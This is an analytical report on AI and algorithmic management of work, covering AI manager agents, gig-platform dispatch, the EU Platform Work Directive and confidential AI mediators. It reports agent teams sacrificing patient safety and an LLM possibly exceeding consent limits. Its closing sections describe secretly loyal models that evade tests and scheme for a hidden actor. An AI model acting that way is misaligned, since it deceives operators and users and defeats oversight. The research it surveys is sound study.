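|---|---|---|
| It had to take a randomly chosen type of action at each step | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| It reasoned about what to do at each step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
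| It assigned every task at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

Step-by-step management did worse on the main goal than assigning all the work at once. It also took longer in 16 of the 20 projects, partly because tasks given to people held up everything that depended on them. But it followed the rules better, especially on projects with a lot of documentation. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models may manage better. Software also played the human workers, which is a more lasting limitation because the tests can't show whether real employees would trust an AI manager, argue with it or quietly swap tasks among themselves.

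Masters and colleagues discuss several ways such a system could harm workers, including misplaced blame. Suppose the manager asks Lena to finish a report without telling her that another worker's figures failed a check. The client sees a bad report with her name on it. The researchers recommend a permanent log of the manager's actions and messages, which would show that Lena was never warned.

That log would also be a detailed record of Lena's working day. The researchers acknowledge that monitoring could expose sensitive information, and suggest techniques such as differential privacy, a way to publish statistics about a group without revealing any individual's contribution. This works for a report on the team's average speed but is much less useful for assigning tasks, because the manager has to know what each person can do.

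The manager could also learn from past data to give the best work to AI agents or to one group of people. Masters and colleagues want fairness built into its objective, for example through envy-freeness, which requires that no worker prefers someone else's set of tasks. If two people want the only interesting task in a project, no assignment can meet this standard. The manager would have to balance their work over several projects, so its objective would need to cover more than the current project.

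The same problem affects skills. The researchers note that it can be worth giving people tasks so that they learn or keep their abilities. Imagine an AI agent that writes reports of quality 0.90 and a trainee who starts at 0.60, improves by 0.05 with each report and stops at 0.95. The trainee's first six reports fall short of the agent's by a total of 1.05 points. The seventh is equally good and each later one is better by 0.05, so it takes 28 reports to make up the loss. A manager judged on a project with 20 reports would choose the agent, even if the company would benefit from training the person within a year or two.

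A Manager Agent could run projects in ordinary offices as well as on the work platforms that European Union law regulates. Masters and colleagues call for clear accountability and continuous auditing. Their tests measured how well the manager served the client, but not how evenly it distributed good work or how much its human workers learned.

### People as callable resources

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human Tool* that when AI is better at a task, people who have to organise and check everything can become a bottleneck because their attention is limited. In their system, an LLM runs the project and calls on a person much as it would call a search engine or a calculator. The design borrows from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI systems to outside tools.

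Each person has a profile with three parts. Capabilities cover skills such as creativity and the ability to act in the physical world. Information covers expertise, private knowledge and preferences. Authority covers which decisions the person must approve and what the AI may learn about that person. One sample profile describes a traveller who leaves most choices to the AI but makes the major ones herself, and shares only minimal personal information.

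The researchers tested the system with 32 people, each of whom worked alone with GPT-4o on travel plans or story outlines. They compared a version in which the AI directed the work with one in which the person directed the AI. Travel plans met 86.7 per cent of the requirements on average in the AI-led version, compared with 72.7 per cent in the other. Human judges also preferred the stories from the AI-led version. Participants reported less mental effort when writing stories with the AI in charge, but the difference for travel plans was not statistically significant.

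The reason for the improvement is less certain, because the AI-led version also broke tasks into steps, encouraged people and asked them probing questions. Participants credited the clear steps, and a version that offered the same guidance but left the person in charge might have done as well. Some felt "carried along" by the AI. Tang and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints where users can take back control.

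The consent limits are a good idea, but in this system they are instructions to the LLM, and nothing else in the described design would prevent it from asking for more information than the profile allows. In the study, participants assessed how well the AI sought authorisation, but not how often it overstepped the limits. A stronger design would keep private information inaccessible to the model until the person released it.

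Each participant was also both worker and client, so the AI served one person's wishes. In a company, an employer might write the profile, and refusing a request could have consequences. Even a profile that employees filled in themselves could affect their careers. If a modest designer rated her creativity as average and a more confident colleague rated his as excellent, the AI might send him all the creative work. He would then get more practice and have more finished designs to show at his next review.

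### AI agents that hire people

RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise paid tasks to people. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*, citing WIRED, reports that an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer after detecting that supplies were low. It is hard to say how common such cases are.

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 listings from the site's first weeks. About a third (99) came through connections designed for software instead of the ordinary website. This does not prove that an AI agent decided to hire anyone, because a person can use the same connections, and an agent using a web browser would look like a human customer. All 99 listings were labeled "human", so applicants could not rely on the label to learn who or what was hiring them.

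A later audit found more open labelling but few listings from agents. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, and removed those that did not advertise a task. Of the remaining 779, 72 (about 9 per cent) had a label naming an agent or bot, and these came from 20 displayed names. Users or platforms supply the labels, and YeckehZaare warns that the labels cannot show who designed or supervised a task.

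Nearly half of the listings in the audit required workers to act in the physical world, 37 per cent asked for photographs and 31 per cent asked for proof of identity. Of the listings labelled as coming from agents or bots, 75 per cent involved at least one of physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55 per cent of those labelled as coming from humans. YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the data and treats it as a hypothesis. An agent that cannot visit a site may need more proof that someone else did, but the small number of agent accounts could also explain the difference.

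Both studies counted advertisements, not completed jobs. More than half of the 779 tasks were already cancelled when YeckehZaare collected them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, calls for studies of other platforms and longer periods before anyone generalises from RentAHuman. It also lists discriminatory task allocation and workers' informed consent to working for AI agents as open questions. Informed consent is difficult when each worker sees only part of a project. Someone who agrees to photograph a building may not know why the client wants the picture, or what other workers are doing for the same client.

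### Giving one agent responsibility for safety

Dividing work can also leave nobody in charge of the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single AI agents with teams in which one agent managed the project and eight wrote code. All agents in a team ran on the same Anthropic Claude model.

In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so meeting the first goal meant an average of at least $1,445, which broke the second. The agents had to decide how far to sacrifice one goal for the other.

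Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, in a second task, recommending news articles, so a model's results on one task did not predict how its teams would behave on another.

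Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the sepsis teams. In one, the project manager made one coder the safety lead, who was responsible for the whole system and could edit anyone's files. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing the work. The table gives the estimated improvement over an ordinary team, averaged across models, and the share of that improvement that the researchers could attribute to agents testing the finished system, finding harm and trying to fix it.

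| Change | More sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does all the work | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 74% |
| Safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Safety lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The combination was the most reliable. A safety lead alone worked well with three of the five models. Having agents review each other's code did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety.

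The likely reason is diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents do less about a problem because others could deal with it. An agent assigned one module often never ran the complete system on patient data. Even if it noticed a problem, it might not act because the faulty code belonged to someone else. Telling agents to stick to their assignments predictably causes this, and a Manager Agent that splits a project into narrow tasks could cause it too.

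The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. Another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded whether agents had tested or fixed the system. It had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its findings, but it had to support each positive one with a quotation. In the news task, the explanation clearly accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

Appointing a safety lead also favors one of the two goals. The researchers used the single agent's choice as their baseline and wanted the team to return to it. Compared with the ordinary team, though, appointing the lead shifted the outcome toward treating more patients at a higher cost. That is sensible when a missed case is fatal. An operator who appointed a cost lead with the same powers might well get the opposite result, without changing the stated goals or any other agent's instructions.

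The study had no human participants, so it does not directly test how a safety lead would affect a human team. A similar effect is plausible, because the idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from research on human bystanders. But the AI lead could edit every file, and the other agents had no careers to protect. An employee with a safety title may lack the time or standing to change a colleague's work, and colleagues may resent the attempt.

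## Ride and delivery dispatch and the EU Platform Work Directive

Ride-hailing and delivery companies used software to assign work long before anyone proposed AI managers for offices. These companies' interests openly differ from those of the people they coordinate. Drivers want well-paid trips with little waiting, while the company gains from low pay and a large pool of idle drivers, which lets it promise customers a quick pickup. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

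### How a job reaches a driver

Platforms keep the details of dispatch secret, but the basic steps are simple. When a customer places an order, the software estimates how soon each available driver could arrive. It can offer the job to the nearest one, or wait a few seconds, collect several requests and match them all together. The second method solves the same kind of assignment problem as matching reviewers to papers. Suppose two passengers request a car a few seconds apart and two drivers are free:

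| | Passenger 1 | Passenger 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 2 minutes away | 3 minutes away |
| Driver B | 4 minutes away | 12 minutes away |

If Passenger 1 asks first and gets Driver A, the nearest driver, Passenger 2 has to wait 12 minutes for Driver B, and the two waits total 14 minutes. Matching both requests at once sends Driver B to Passenger 1 and Driver A to Passenger 2, which cuts the total to 7 minutes.

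The platform also sets the pay. Uber used to calculate UK fares from time and distance and keep a fixed commission of 20 and later 25 per cent. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes the dynamic pricing that Uber introduced in 2023. Uber now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on the place, the time, the chance that either side will cancel, and other factors it does not disclose. Before accepting, the driver sees the offered pay but not the passenger's fare, and Uber bars drivers from asking passengers about it.

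A driver's past behaviour may affect later offers. Drivers told Binns and colleagues that they accepted poor jobs because they suspected that refusing would bring them fewer offers. The evidence that refusing has this effect is weak. Drivers whose hourly pay held up under dynamic pricing did accept a somewhat larger share of offers, but they may simply have received better ones. In February 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was working on "targeting of different trips to different drivers" according to their preferences and behaviour. Such a system could learn that one driver will take £8 for a trip that another refuses below £10, and offer each the least they would accept. Nobody has shown that Uber does this, and drivers could not easily find out because they do not see each other's offers.

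### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

Every Monday, Deliveroo's riders in Italy could book work sessions for the following week. The 15 per cent with the best statistics could book from 11:00, the next 25 per cent from 15:00, and everyone else from 17:00, according to the Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (2021). One statistic measured reliability, which fell if a rider booked a session and did not log in within 15 minutes of its start. The other measured how often the rider was available on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings. A rider who had been in all three groups testified that he could book up to 40 hours in the first, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the third.

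Deliveroo never told the court its exact formula. Suppose reliability was the share of the last 14 booked days that a rider actually worked, and that riders needed 95 per cent for the first group and 90 per cent for the second:

| Rider | Days missed | Reason | Reliability | Can book from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giulia | 0 | – | 100% | 11:00 |
| Paolo | 1 | Overslept | 93% | 15:00 |
| Sofia | 2 | Flu | 86% | 17:00 |
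| Marco | 2 | Strike | 86% | 17:00 |

If the witness's experience was typical, Sofia and Marco could go from a full week's work to an hour or two. The penalty could also last much longer than the absence, because Deliveroo's website referred to the last 14 days worked, not 14 calendar days. A rider who worked five days a week would clear a missed day from the record in under three weeks, while one who could get only one day a week would need 14 weeks.

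*Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (Fondazione Marco Biagi, 2020) reports that the court ruled against Deliveroo on 31 December 2020 in a case brought by three trade unions. The judge held that the ranking was indirectly discriminatory because it treated riders who were ill or on strike like those who stayed away for a trivial reason. The ranking is neutral if the baseline is equal treatment of every absence, but the court used a different baseline.

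Deliveroo had argued that striking riders could avoid the penalty by cancelling a session before it began, or by logging in and delivering nothing. The judge answered that early cancellation would let the company replace the strikers and make the strike pointless. To log in, riders had to be inside the delivery zone, so a striker would have had to turn up for work. The company also said that it did not know, or want to know, why anyone missed a session. But its own witness said that staff corrected riders' statistics after certain accidents and after technical failures of the site. The judge concluded that the company had deliberately ignored every other reason.

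There was less evidence of actual harm. Purificato's *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm* describes the order as finding the booking system "potentially discriminatory". DP Tribune's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' Deliveroo rider ranking algorithm* reports that Deliveroo's Italian manager said no actual case of discrimination had emerged at the trial. The law did not require the unions to identify a victim. A union official testified that riders hesitated to strike because of the ranking, but nobody measured how many strikes it prevented or how many hours strikers lost.

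Deliveroo had to pay the unions €50,000, according to Vice's *Court rules Deliveroo used discriminatory algorithm*. The company had already stopped using the ranking in November 2020. In a statement included in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*, Deliveroo called the ranking part of an old, optional booking model. The judge had found that the alternative, logging in without a booking, was of limited use because bookings could fill most of the available sessions.

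The case did not reveal how Deliveroo chose a rider for each order. Deliveroo told the court that its "Frank" algorithm assigned orders and had nothing to do with the booking statistics, but many reports called the algorithm that the court condemned "Frank".

### What Uber drivers learned by pooling their data

European and UK data protection law lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, helped 258 Uber drivers in the UK do this. Binns and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, then analysed the records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, using measures that drivers helped choose.

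| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and before drivers' costs | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time logged in and available, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time driving to a passenger or on a trip | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The first measure follows the UK employment tribunal's definition of working time and the second follows Uber's. Dividing one by the other shows drivers spent about 60 per cent of their available time on jobs before the change and 53 per cent after. Most of the fall in hourly pay therefore came from longer waits rather than lower pay while driving. Drivers blamed a wave of recruitment, which could have lengthened waits even under the old pricing.

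The averages also hide large differences between drivers. Of the 114 drivers with records for the full two years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25 per cent, but the median rose to 29 per cent. On some trips Uber kept more than half, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It tended to take a larger share of expensive fares, which explains how it could earn more without raising its average rate. If it takes 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare, its average rate is 25 per cent, but it keeps £17 of the £50, compared with £12.50 at a flat 25 per cent.

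Binns and colleagues calculate that the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on a trip rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 in 2020–2022 to £11.70 in 2023–2024. They adjusted pay for inflation but do not say whether they adjusted these figures. UK consumer prices rose by about a fifth between the midpoints of the two periods, so the real increase may have been nearer 15 per cent.

The claim that pay became less predictable also needs qualifying. The researchers trained a model on one year's trips and tested how well it predicted pay the next year. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The model scored 0.84 for 2022, −54 for 2023 and 0.89 for 2024. The new prices followed a pattern that a model could learn, though one driver would find this much harder than researchers with more than a million trips. Part of the drop in 2023 may have come from the data files,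 since Uber changed what some fields recorded in 2022. A model trained on trips from 2017 still scored 0.79 for 2023.

The sample is small compared with Uber's 100,000 or so UK drivers, and drivers with complaints may have been more likely to join. The study also cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. But the findings on Uber's share come from the company's records, and *FairFare* (2025) provides similar evidence from the United States. In its data on 76,625 rides from 45 drivers, customers paid $24.71 on average and drivers received $13.60 before tips, or 55 per cent. Uber did not necessarily keep all the rest, since fares can include taxes and other fees.

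Uber had already responded to press reports that it took as much as 47 per cent of some fares. It said that its share was not that high when averaged over a week, and that it had been stable for many years. The study's unchanged average supports the claim of stability. In late 2024 Uber began to show drivers its average share each week, but a weekly average doesn't show whether Uber takes a larger share of the most expensive fares.

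### Shorter waits and less favouritism

Dispatch software can clearly shorten waits, as the two-passenger example shows. But having more idle drivers shortens them too, and those drivers bear most of the cost. If drivers are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance from a passenger to the nearest one is

distance = 1 / (2√d)

where d is the number of idle drivers per square kilometre. One driver per square kilometre gives an average distance of 500 metres, and four give 250 metres. Halving the distance therefore takes four times as many idle drivers. Uber does not pay for waiting time, so it has little reason to keep that number down. In most months since 2023, the drivers in Binns and colleagues' sample spent more time waiting for jobs than carrying passengers.

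One driver in the study suggested that Uber could use its demand forecasts to advise drivers when to work. This could cut waiting for both drivers and passengers. But if Uber also limited how many drivers could work at busy times, it would need a rule for deciding who got those hours. Ranking drivers by reliability could bring back the problem from Bologna. Paying drivers for waiting time would instead give Uber a direct reason to avoid recruiting too many of them.

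The argument about favouritism is also partly right. A human dispatcher at a taxi office can save the airport runs for friends, and software that applies the same rule to everyone removes that opportunity. But if the rule is unfair, it affects every driver. A human dispatcher who knew that Sofia had flu might have excused her, although one who disliked unions might have punished Marco on purpose. Earlier research that Binns and colleagues cite found that people consider algorithmic management less fair than decisions by human managers, but it measured perceptions rather than who gets the best jobs. A proper comparison would need detailed records from offices with human dispatchers, and few are likely to have them. Dispatch software does keep such records, so favouritism is easier to detect if outsiders can get access to them.

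### Dutch rulings on data and dismissal

Uber's European headquarters is in Amsterdam, so Dutch courts and regulators have handled several disputes over drivers' data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers' claims against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. It ordered Uber to explain how automated decisions affected drivers' work and pay, and Ola to explain how it used earnings profiles and fraud probability scores. The court did not accept trade secrecy as a sufficient reason to withhold these explanations. In a related case, it found that human involvement in Uber's dismissal of several drivers had been little more than symbolic.

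Drivers can learn from such explanations which factors count, but not how the results differ across the workforce. Getting the data can also be difficult. The Dutch regulator fined Uber €10 million in 2023, partly because the company had made access unnecessarily complicated, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations*.

In August 2026 the regulator imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824.99 million, for blocking drivers' accounts automatically. It found that no human had taken part in decisions to suspend drivers over suspected fraud or to suspend or remove them over low ratings (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). Uber plans to appeal (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) and denies ever having automated permanent removals (Reuters, *Netherlands*, 2026). The case began in 2020 with a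 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

### What the Platform Work Directive reveals

The EU's Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) gives workers some of these rights without a lawsuit. It presumes that people are employees if the facts show that a platform directs and controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise. Most of its rules on algorithmic management also cover the self-employed.

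| Rule | What workers or regulators gain | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data | A ban on certain uses of personal data | Whether permitted data, such as missed shifts, stand in for illness or union activity |
| Information | The main factors in automated decisions, their relative importance, and notice of changes that affect working conditions | The exact formula, and which groups gain or lose from it |
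| Human oversight | An evaluation at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved, and a human decision on every suspension or dismissal | How carefully the human considered the case |
| Human review | An explanation, a contact person, and a written reply to a challenge within two weeks | Whether the same problem affected thousands of others |
| General statistics | The number of workers and, on request, their average hours and income | How pay varies around the average, and what customers paid |

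The directive bars platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotions or private conversations, or to collect data on them while they are neither working nor offering to work. Platforms also may not use these systems to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union or taking collective action. Nor may they use them to infer details such as a worker's health, political opinions or union membership, or to identify workers by comparing their biometric data with a database.

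Under these limits, a platform repairing a ranking like Deliveroo's could not have its software guess which absent riders were ill or on strike. It could let riders explain their absences to a member of staff, but some strikers would not want to identify themselves. A simpler option would be to ignore each rider's first few absences in a given period without asking for reasons. Dropping the ranking, as Deliveroo did, avoids the problem.

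The information rules would probably have exposed the Deliveroo ranking, because the company would have had to explain that missed sessions reduced a rider's priority. They would do less to expose Uber's pricing. Uber would have to explain the main factors that determine drivers' pay, but the directive does not specifically require it to tell drivers what passengers pay. Binns and colleagues note that a Colorado law requires platforms to disclose the fare before a driver accepts a ride.

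Averages can also hide a change that harms most workers. Suppose 100 drivers each earn £15 an hour. After a software change, 80 earn £14 and 20 earn £19, so the average is still £15. Each of the 80 could ask why they got a particular offer and receive a truthful answer without learning that most of the other drivers had lost money too. The platform must cover equal treatment in its evaluation, but it carries out that evaluation itself and could miss this pattern.

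Several other provisions could help workers find it. Platforms must provide a private channel for workers to contact each other, so drivers could compare offers. Workers can have their data sent directly to a third party, which would make it easier to repeat the Oxford-led study. Their representatives can bring in an expert, at the platform's expense if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Courts can order a platform to hand over relevant evidence, even if it is confidential.

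The right to human review does not apply to people who count as "business users" under a separate EU law on online platforms. A platform might therefore argue that some self-employed workers are businesses offering services to consumers and have no right to a review under the directive. Platforms that break the data protection rules on algorithmic management can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is the same maximum as for the most serious breaches of general data protection law.

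### Four countries met the deadline

The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to Haász (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that gave platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into effect. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries that had adopted laws and eight, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published even a draft.

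On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The article does not mention legal action against governments that missed the deadline. Simet and Bacciarelli want the Commission to start infringement proceedings promptly. Such proceedings can be expensive for governments. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting an earlier directive on whistleblowers.

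Laws that countries pass late may also be weak. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions warn other countries plan to weaken existing labour laws. The directive bars governments from using it as a reason to reduce existing protection, but someone may have to go to court to enforce this.

Workers generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law. But general data protection law already applies throughout the EU. Until Germany passes its own law, a courier in Berlin who wants to know how an app ranks her can start by requesting her data and comparing it with other couriers' data, as the Uber drivers did.

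## Proposals for confidential AI go-betweens

Couriers can compare how an app treats them because each is allowed to see and share their own records. Some proposed AI coordinators would work with information that the parties refuse to show each other, which would make such comparisons much harder. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society can prepare for very powerful AI, describes several in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026). Most of the systems in the paper do not exist yet.

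### What Forethought proposes

The simplest design is a facilitator that interviews between 3 and 300 people in private, summarises where they agree and disagree, and revises its proposals until they have wide support. In automated negotiation, each party's AI delegate would bargain through a neutral mediator that hears both sides' secrets and reveals none of them. "Background networking" would use sources such as email and chatbot history to build a private profile of what each person wants, then search for people who could help each other. It would reveal only enough about a match for both people to decide whether to pursue it.

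Other proposed systems would check whether organisations tell the truth. Two companies could agree on a list of questions and let an AI inspector read all of one company's records. The inspector would report its answers to both companies, say whether it had seen everything it needed, and delete the data. A similar system could compare a public body's statements with its internal files. Forethought thinks this kind of oversight could have prevented hundreds of wrongful prosecutions in the UK Post Office's Horizon scandal.

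Forethought argues that slow bargaining and the risks of honesty prevent many deals that would benefit everyone. A buyer who admits how much she would pay invites the seller to charge exactly that. A country that lets foreign inspectors verify a treaty may expose unrelated military secrets. An intermediary that reads quickly and cannot repeat what it reads would help with both problems. Forethought also thinks that AI developers may need better coordination to slow down, since competition pushes each to go as fast as possible.

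The same confidentiality would protect people with bad aims. Forethought lists price-setting, crime rings, coup plots, and collusion between AI companies against the rest of society. Someone planning a coup has to sound out officers who might report the approach. If each of five officers had a 20 per cent chance of reporting it, there would be only a 33 per cent chance that all five stayed silent. A matchmaker that revealed an interest only when it was mutual would remove much of that risk. It would also reduce the risk of exposure for five couriers who wanted to start a union, and outsiders could not tell the two groups apart.

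Forethought suggests a filter that controls who can see which data, but says it is unsure how best to solve this problem. Whoever wrote the filter would have some influence over which groups could organise in private. Forethought still expects some versions of the technology to do more good than harm, partly because it thinks somebody will build them anyway. That is a good reason to work on safer designs, but a weaker reason to make confidential systems available sooner. The case for open facilitation is stronger because it is of little use to plotters.

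### Why handing over a decision can help

Even parties with no secrets can fail to cooperate if each would gain by cheating. Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to delay a risky product. If both delay, each gets 3 points, and if both release, each gets 1. If only one releases, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, each company scores higher by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and get 1 point each instead of 3.

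The example now adds a mediator that publishes its plan in advance. If both companies hand over their decisions, the mediator delays both products. If only one does, the mediator releases that company's product. The table shows the first company's points.

| First company's choice | Second company delays | Second company releases | Second company hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 3 | 0 | 0 |
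| Release | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Hand over | 5 | 1 | 3 |

If the second company hands its decision to the mediator, the first gets 3 points by doing the same and at most 1 by deciding for itself. The same is true in reverse, so neither can gain by backing out, and handing over is an equilibrium. This works only because the mediator would release the product of a company that handed over alone. If it delayed that product instead, the other company could get 5 points by releasing its own.

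Monderer and Tennenholtz developed this idea in *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (2009). According to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023), they showed that in any game that treats all players alike, some mediator can achieve the highest total payoff in this way. But the mediator cannot force anyone to take part. If each company expects the other to release, neither gains by handing over alone, so they can stay stuck at 1 point each.

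*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested mediators with six LLMs playing four games of this general type. Each LLM tried to maximise its own points and could propose a mediator, and the players voted on which one to use. Average payoffs rose from 0.07 without a mediator to 0.70 with one, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The weakest model, GPT-4o, averaged only 0.24 with mediators because it often failed to hand over its decision when it should have. Ordinary software carried out the mediator's plan, so these results assume a mediator that keeps to its plan. A go-between built on an LLM might be less reliable.

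The table also includes only the two companies. If they were supermarkets and "delay" meant putting off a price cut, the same mediator would sustain a cartel at their customers' expense. Tewolde and colleagues warn about this kind of collusion.

Some mediators may not serve the parties. Ivanov and colleagues found that when they trained a mediator only to maximise the total payoff, players sometimes refused to use it. One reason is that such a mediator would choose a 10–0 outcome over 4–4, and the player who got nothing would do better to stay away. They addressed this by adding constraints that made taking part worthwhile for each player. They also found that the mediator had more power when players could join or leave only at longer intervals. Longer intervals can stabilise a good agreement, but they also make a bad mediator harder to abandon.

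### Two acceptable deals

A stricter rule would require that nobody does worse than they would have done without the mediator. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), players state both whether they want to delegate and what they would do on their own, which gives the mediator a baseline for each player. But the mediator could still steer the outcome under such a rule when several possible deals would each be better than no deal.

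Suppose two firms can earn £10 million from a joint project, and each would accept £4 million or more. Both would then accept either a 6–4 or a 4–6 split. A mediator that prefers the first firm can propose 6–4, and the second will sign because it would otherwise get nothing. No one has lied or leaked a secret, and the deal looks reasonable.

The bias can be detected only across many deals. A fair mediator that chose between the two splits by coin toss would favour the first firm in all of ten deals about once in 1,000 such runs, so a mediator that always favoured that firm would soon look suspicious. But if the mediator favoured the firm 60 per cent of the time, a standard statistical test would require about 200 similar deals to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the bias. By then, the firm would have received about £40 million more than under a fair coin toss.

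A large company might make 200 such deals, but each of its partners might make only one. Confidentiality would stop those partners from pooling their results as the Uber drivers did. The operator could publish anonymous figures on how the mediator divided the gains, but in a small industry even these might reveal who was involved.

A fixed rule would leave less room for bias. Each firm could tell the mediator the least it would accept, and the mediator could split the rest equally. If both honestly said £4 million, each would get £5 million. If one falsely claimed to need £6 million, it would get that much, but if both did, there would be no deal. Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, because theorems rule out a perfect solution unless the system gives up many good deals. An LLM with discretion could try to judge who was exaggerating, but it would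 have more freedom to favour someone.

### What secure hardware can prove

The firms also need to know that the mediator is running the program they agreed on. For high-stakes talks, Forethought suggests exploring ways to show exactly what code is running on a computer in the room with both parties. Chip makers already sell processors with a related feature called remote attestation.

The parties first agree on the complete program, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its instructions. A standard calculation turns the program into a short fingerprint, which would change if anyone altered a single word or weight. The processor loads the program into protected memory, does the same calculation, and signs the resulting fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Each party checks the signature and fingerprint, and only then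 sends its encrypted secrets.

This prevents the operator from quietly swapping the model or adding an instruction to favour one firm. It can also stop the operator from reading the secrets. The parties still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope nobody has found a way to tamper with the hardware. Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes negotiations isn't possible today.

Even perfect hardware would prove only which program ran. If the agreed model tends to choose 6–4 over 4–6, the fingerprint will confirm only that the biased model ran without interference. The parties could read a short program and see that it tossed a coin, but nobody can judge an LLM's impartiality by reading billions of weights. Attestation is more useful after someone has tested the model, because it shows that the mediator is the model they examined. But it doesn't show that the records a company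 gave an AI inspector were genuine.

### Secret loyalties

More seriously, somebody may have built the model to favour a hidden party. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, such as a hostile state or an executive at an AI company, without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The paper reports that people can already train openly available models to have simple secret loyalties that evade tests based only on the model's answers.

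They also point to a leading model in public use that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a post about the same work, limits the term to loyalties that somebody deliberately created, so this case qualifies only if someone intended it. An unintended loyalty could have the same effect on a negotiation.

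*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) considers systematic political bias the least worrying form of tampering because ordinary evaluations can detect it fairly easily. This is less reassuring for a mediator than for a chatbot that praises one government, because a slight preference between two acceptable deals would not look like bias in any single answer. A loyalty that applied only to one company's deals would be even harder to find, because the mediator could divide the gains fairly in 10,000 other negotiations and the average result would look fair.

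The most dangerous kind of secretly loyal model would scheme for its hidden master in many different situations. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models they considered could not yet do this, but that later ones might soon. They recommend combining secure development, checks on training data, tests of the finished model and monitoring during use, because none of these is sufficient alone. Audits for hidden objectives are one part of this defence.

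*AI-enabled coups* (2025) compares secretly loyal AI systems to human spies and argues that leaders within AI projects are the most likely to create them. Unlike a spy, who can attend only one meeting at a time, a few compromised systems could supply an entire AI workforce. The argument concerns a possible future, not a known plot. But a secret loyalty would be unusually valuable in a confidential mediator, because people would tell the mediator things they hid from everyone else.

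### The same few suppliers

Forethought's negotiation design has three AI systems, one for each party and one that mediates between them. If three suppliers had equal market shares and each system were chosen independently, at least two of the three systems would come from the same supplier 78 per cent of the time. All three would come from the same supplier in one negotiation in nine. A tenant who brings her own delegate to a rent negotiation could therefore still depend on the company that supplies the landlord's delegate and the mediator.

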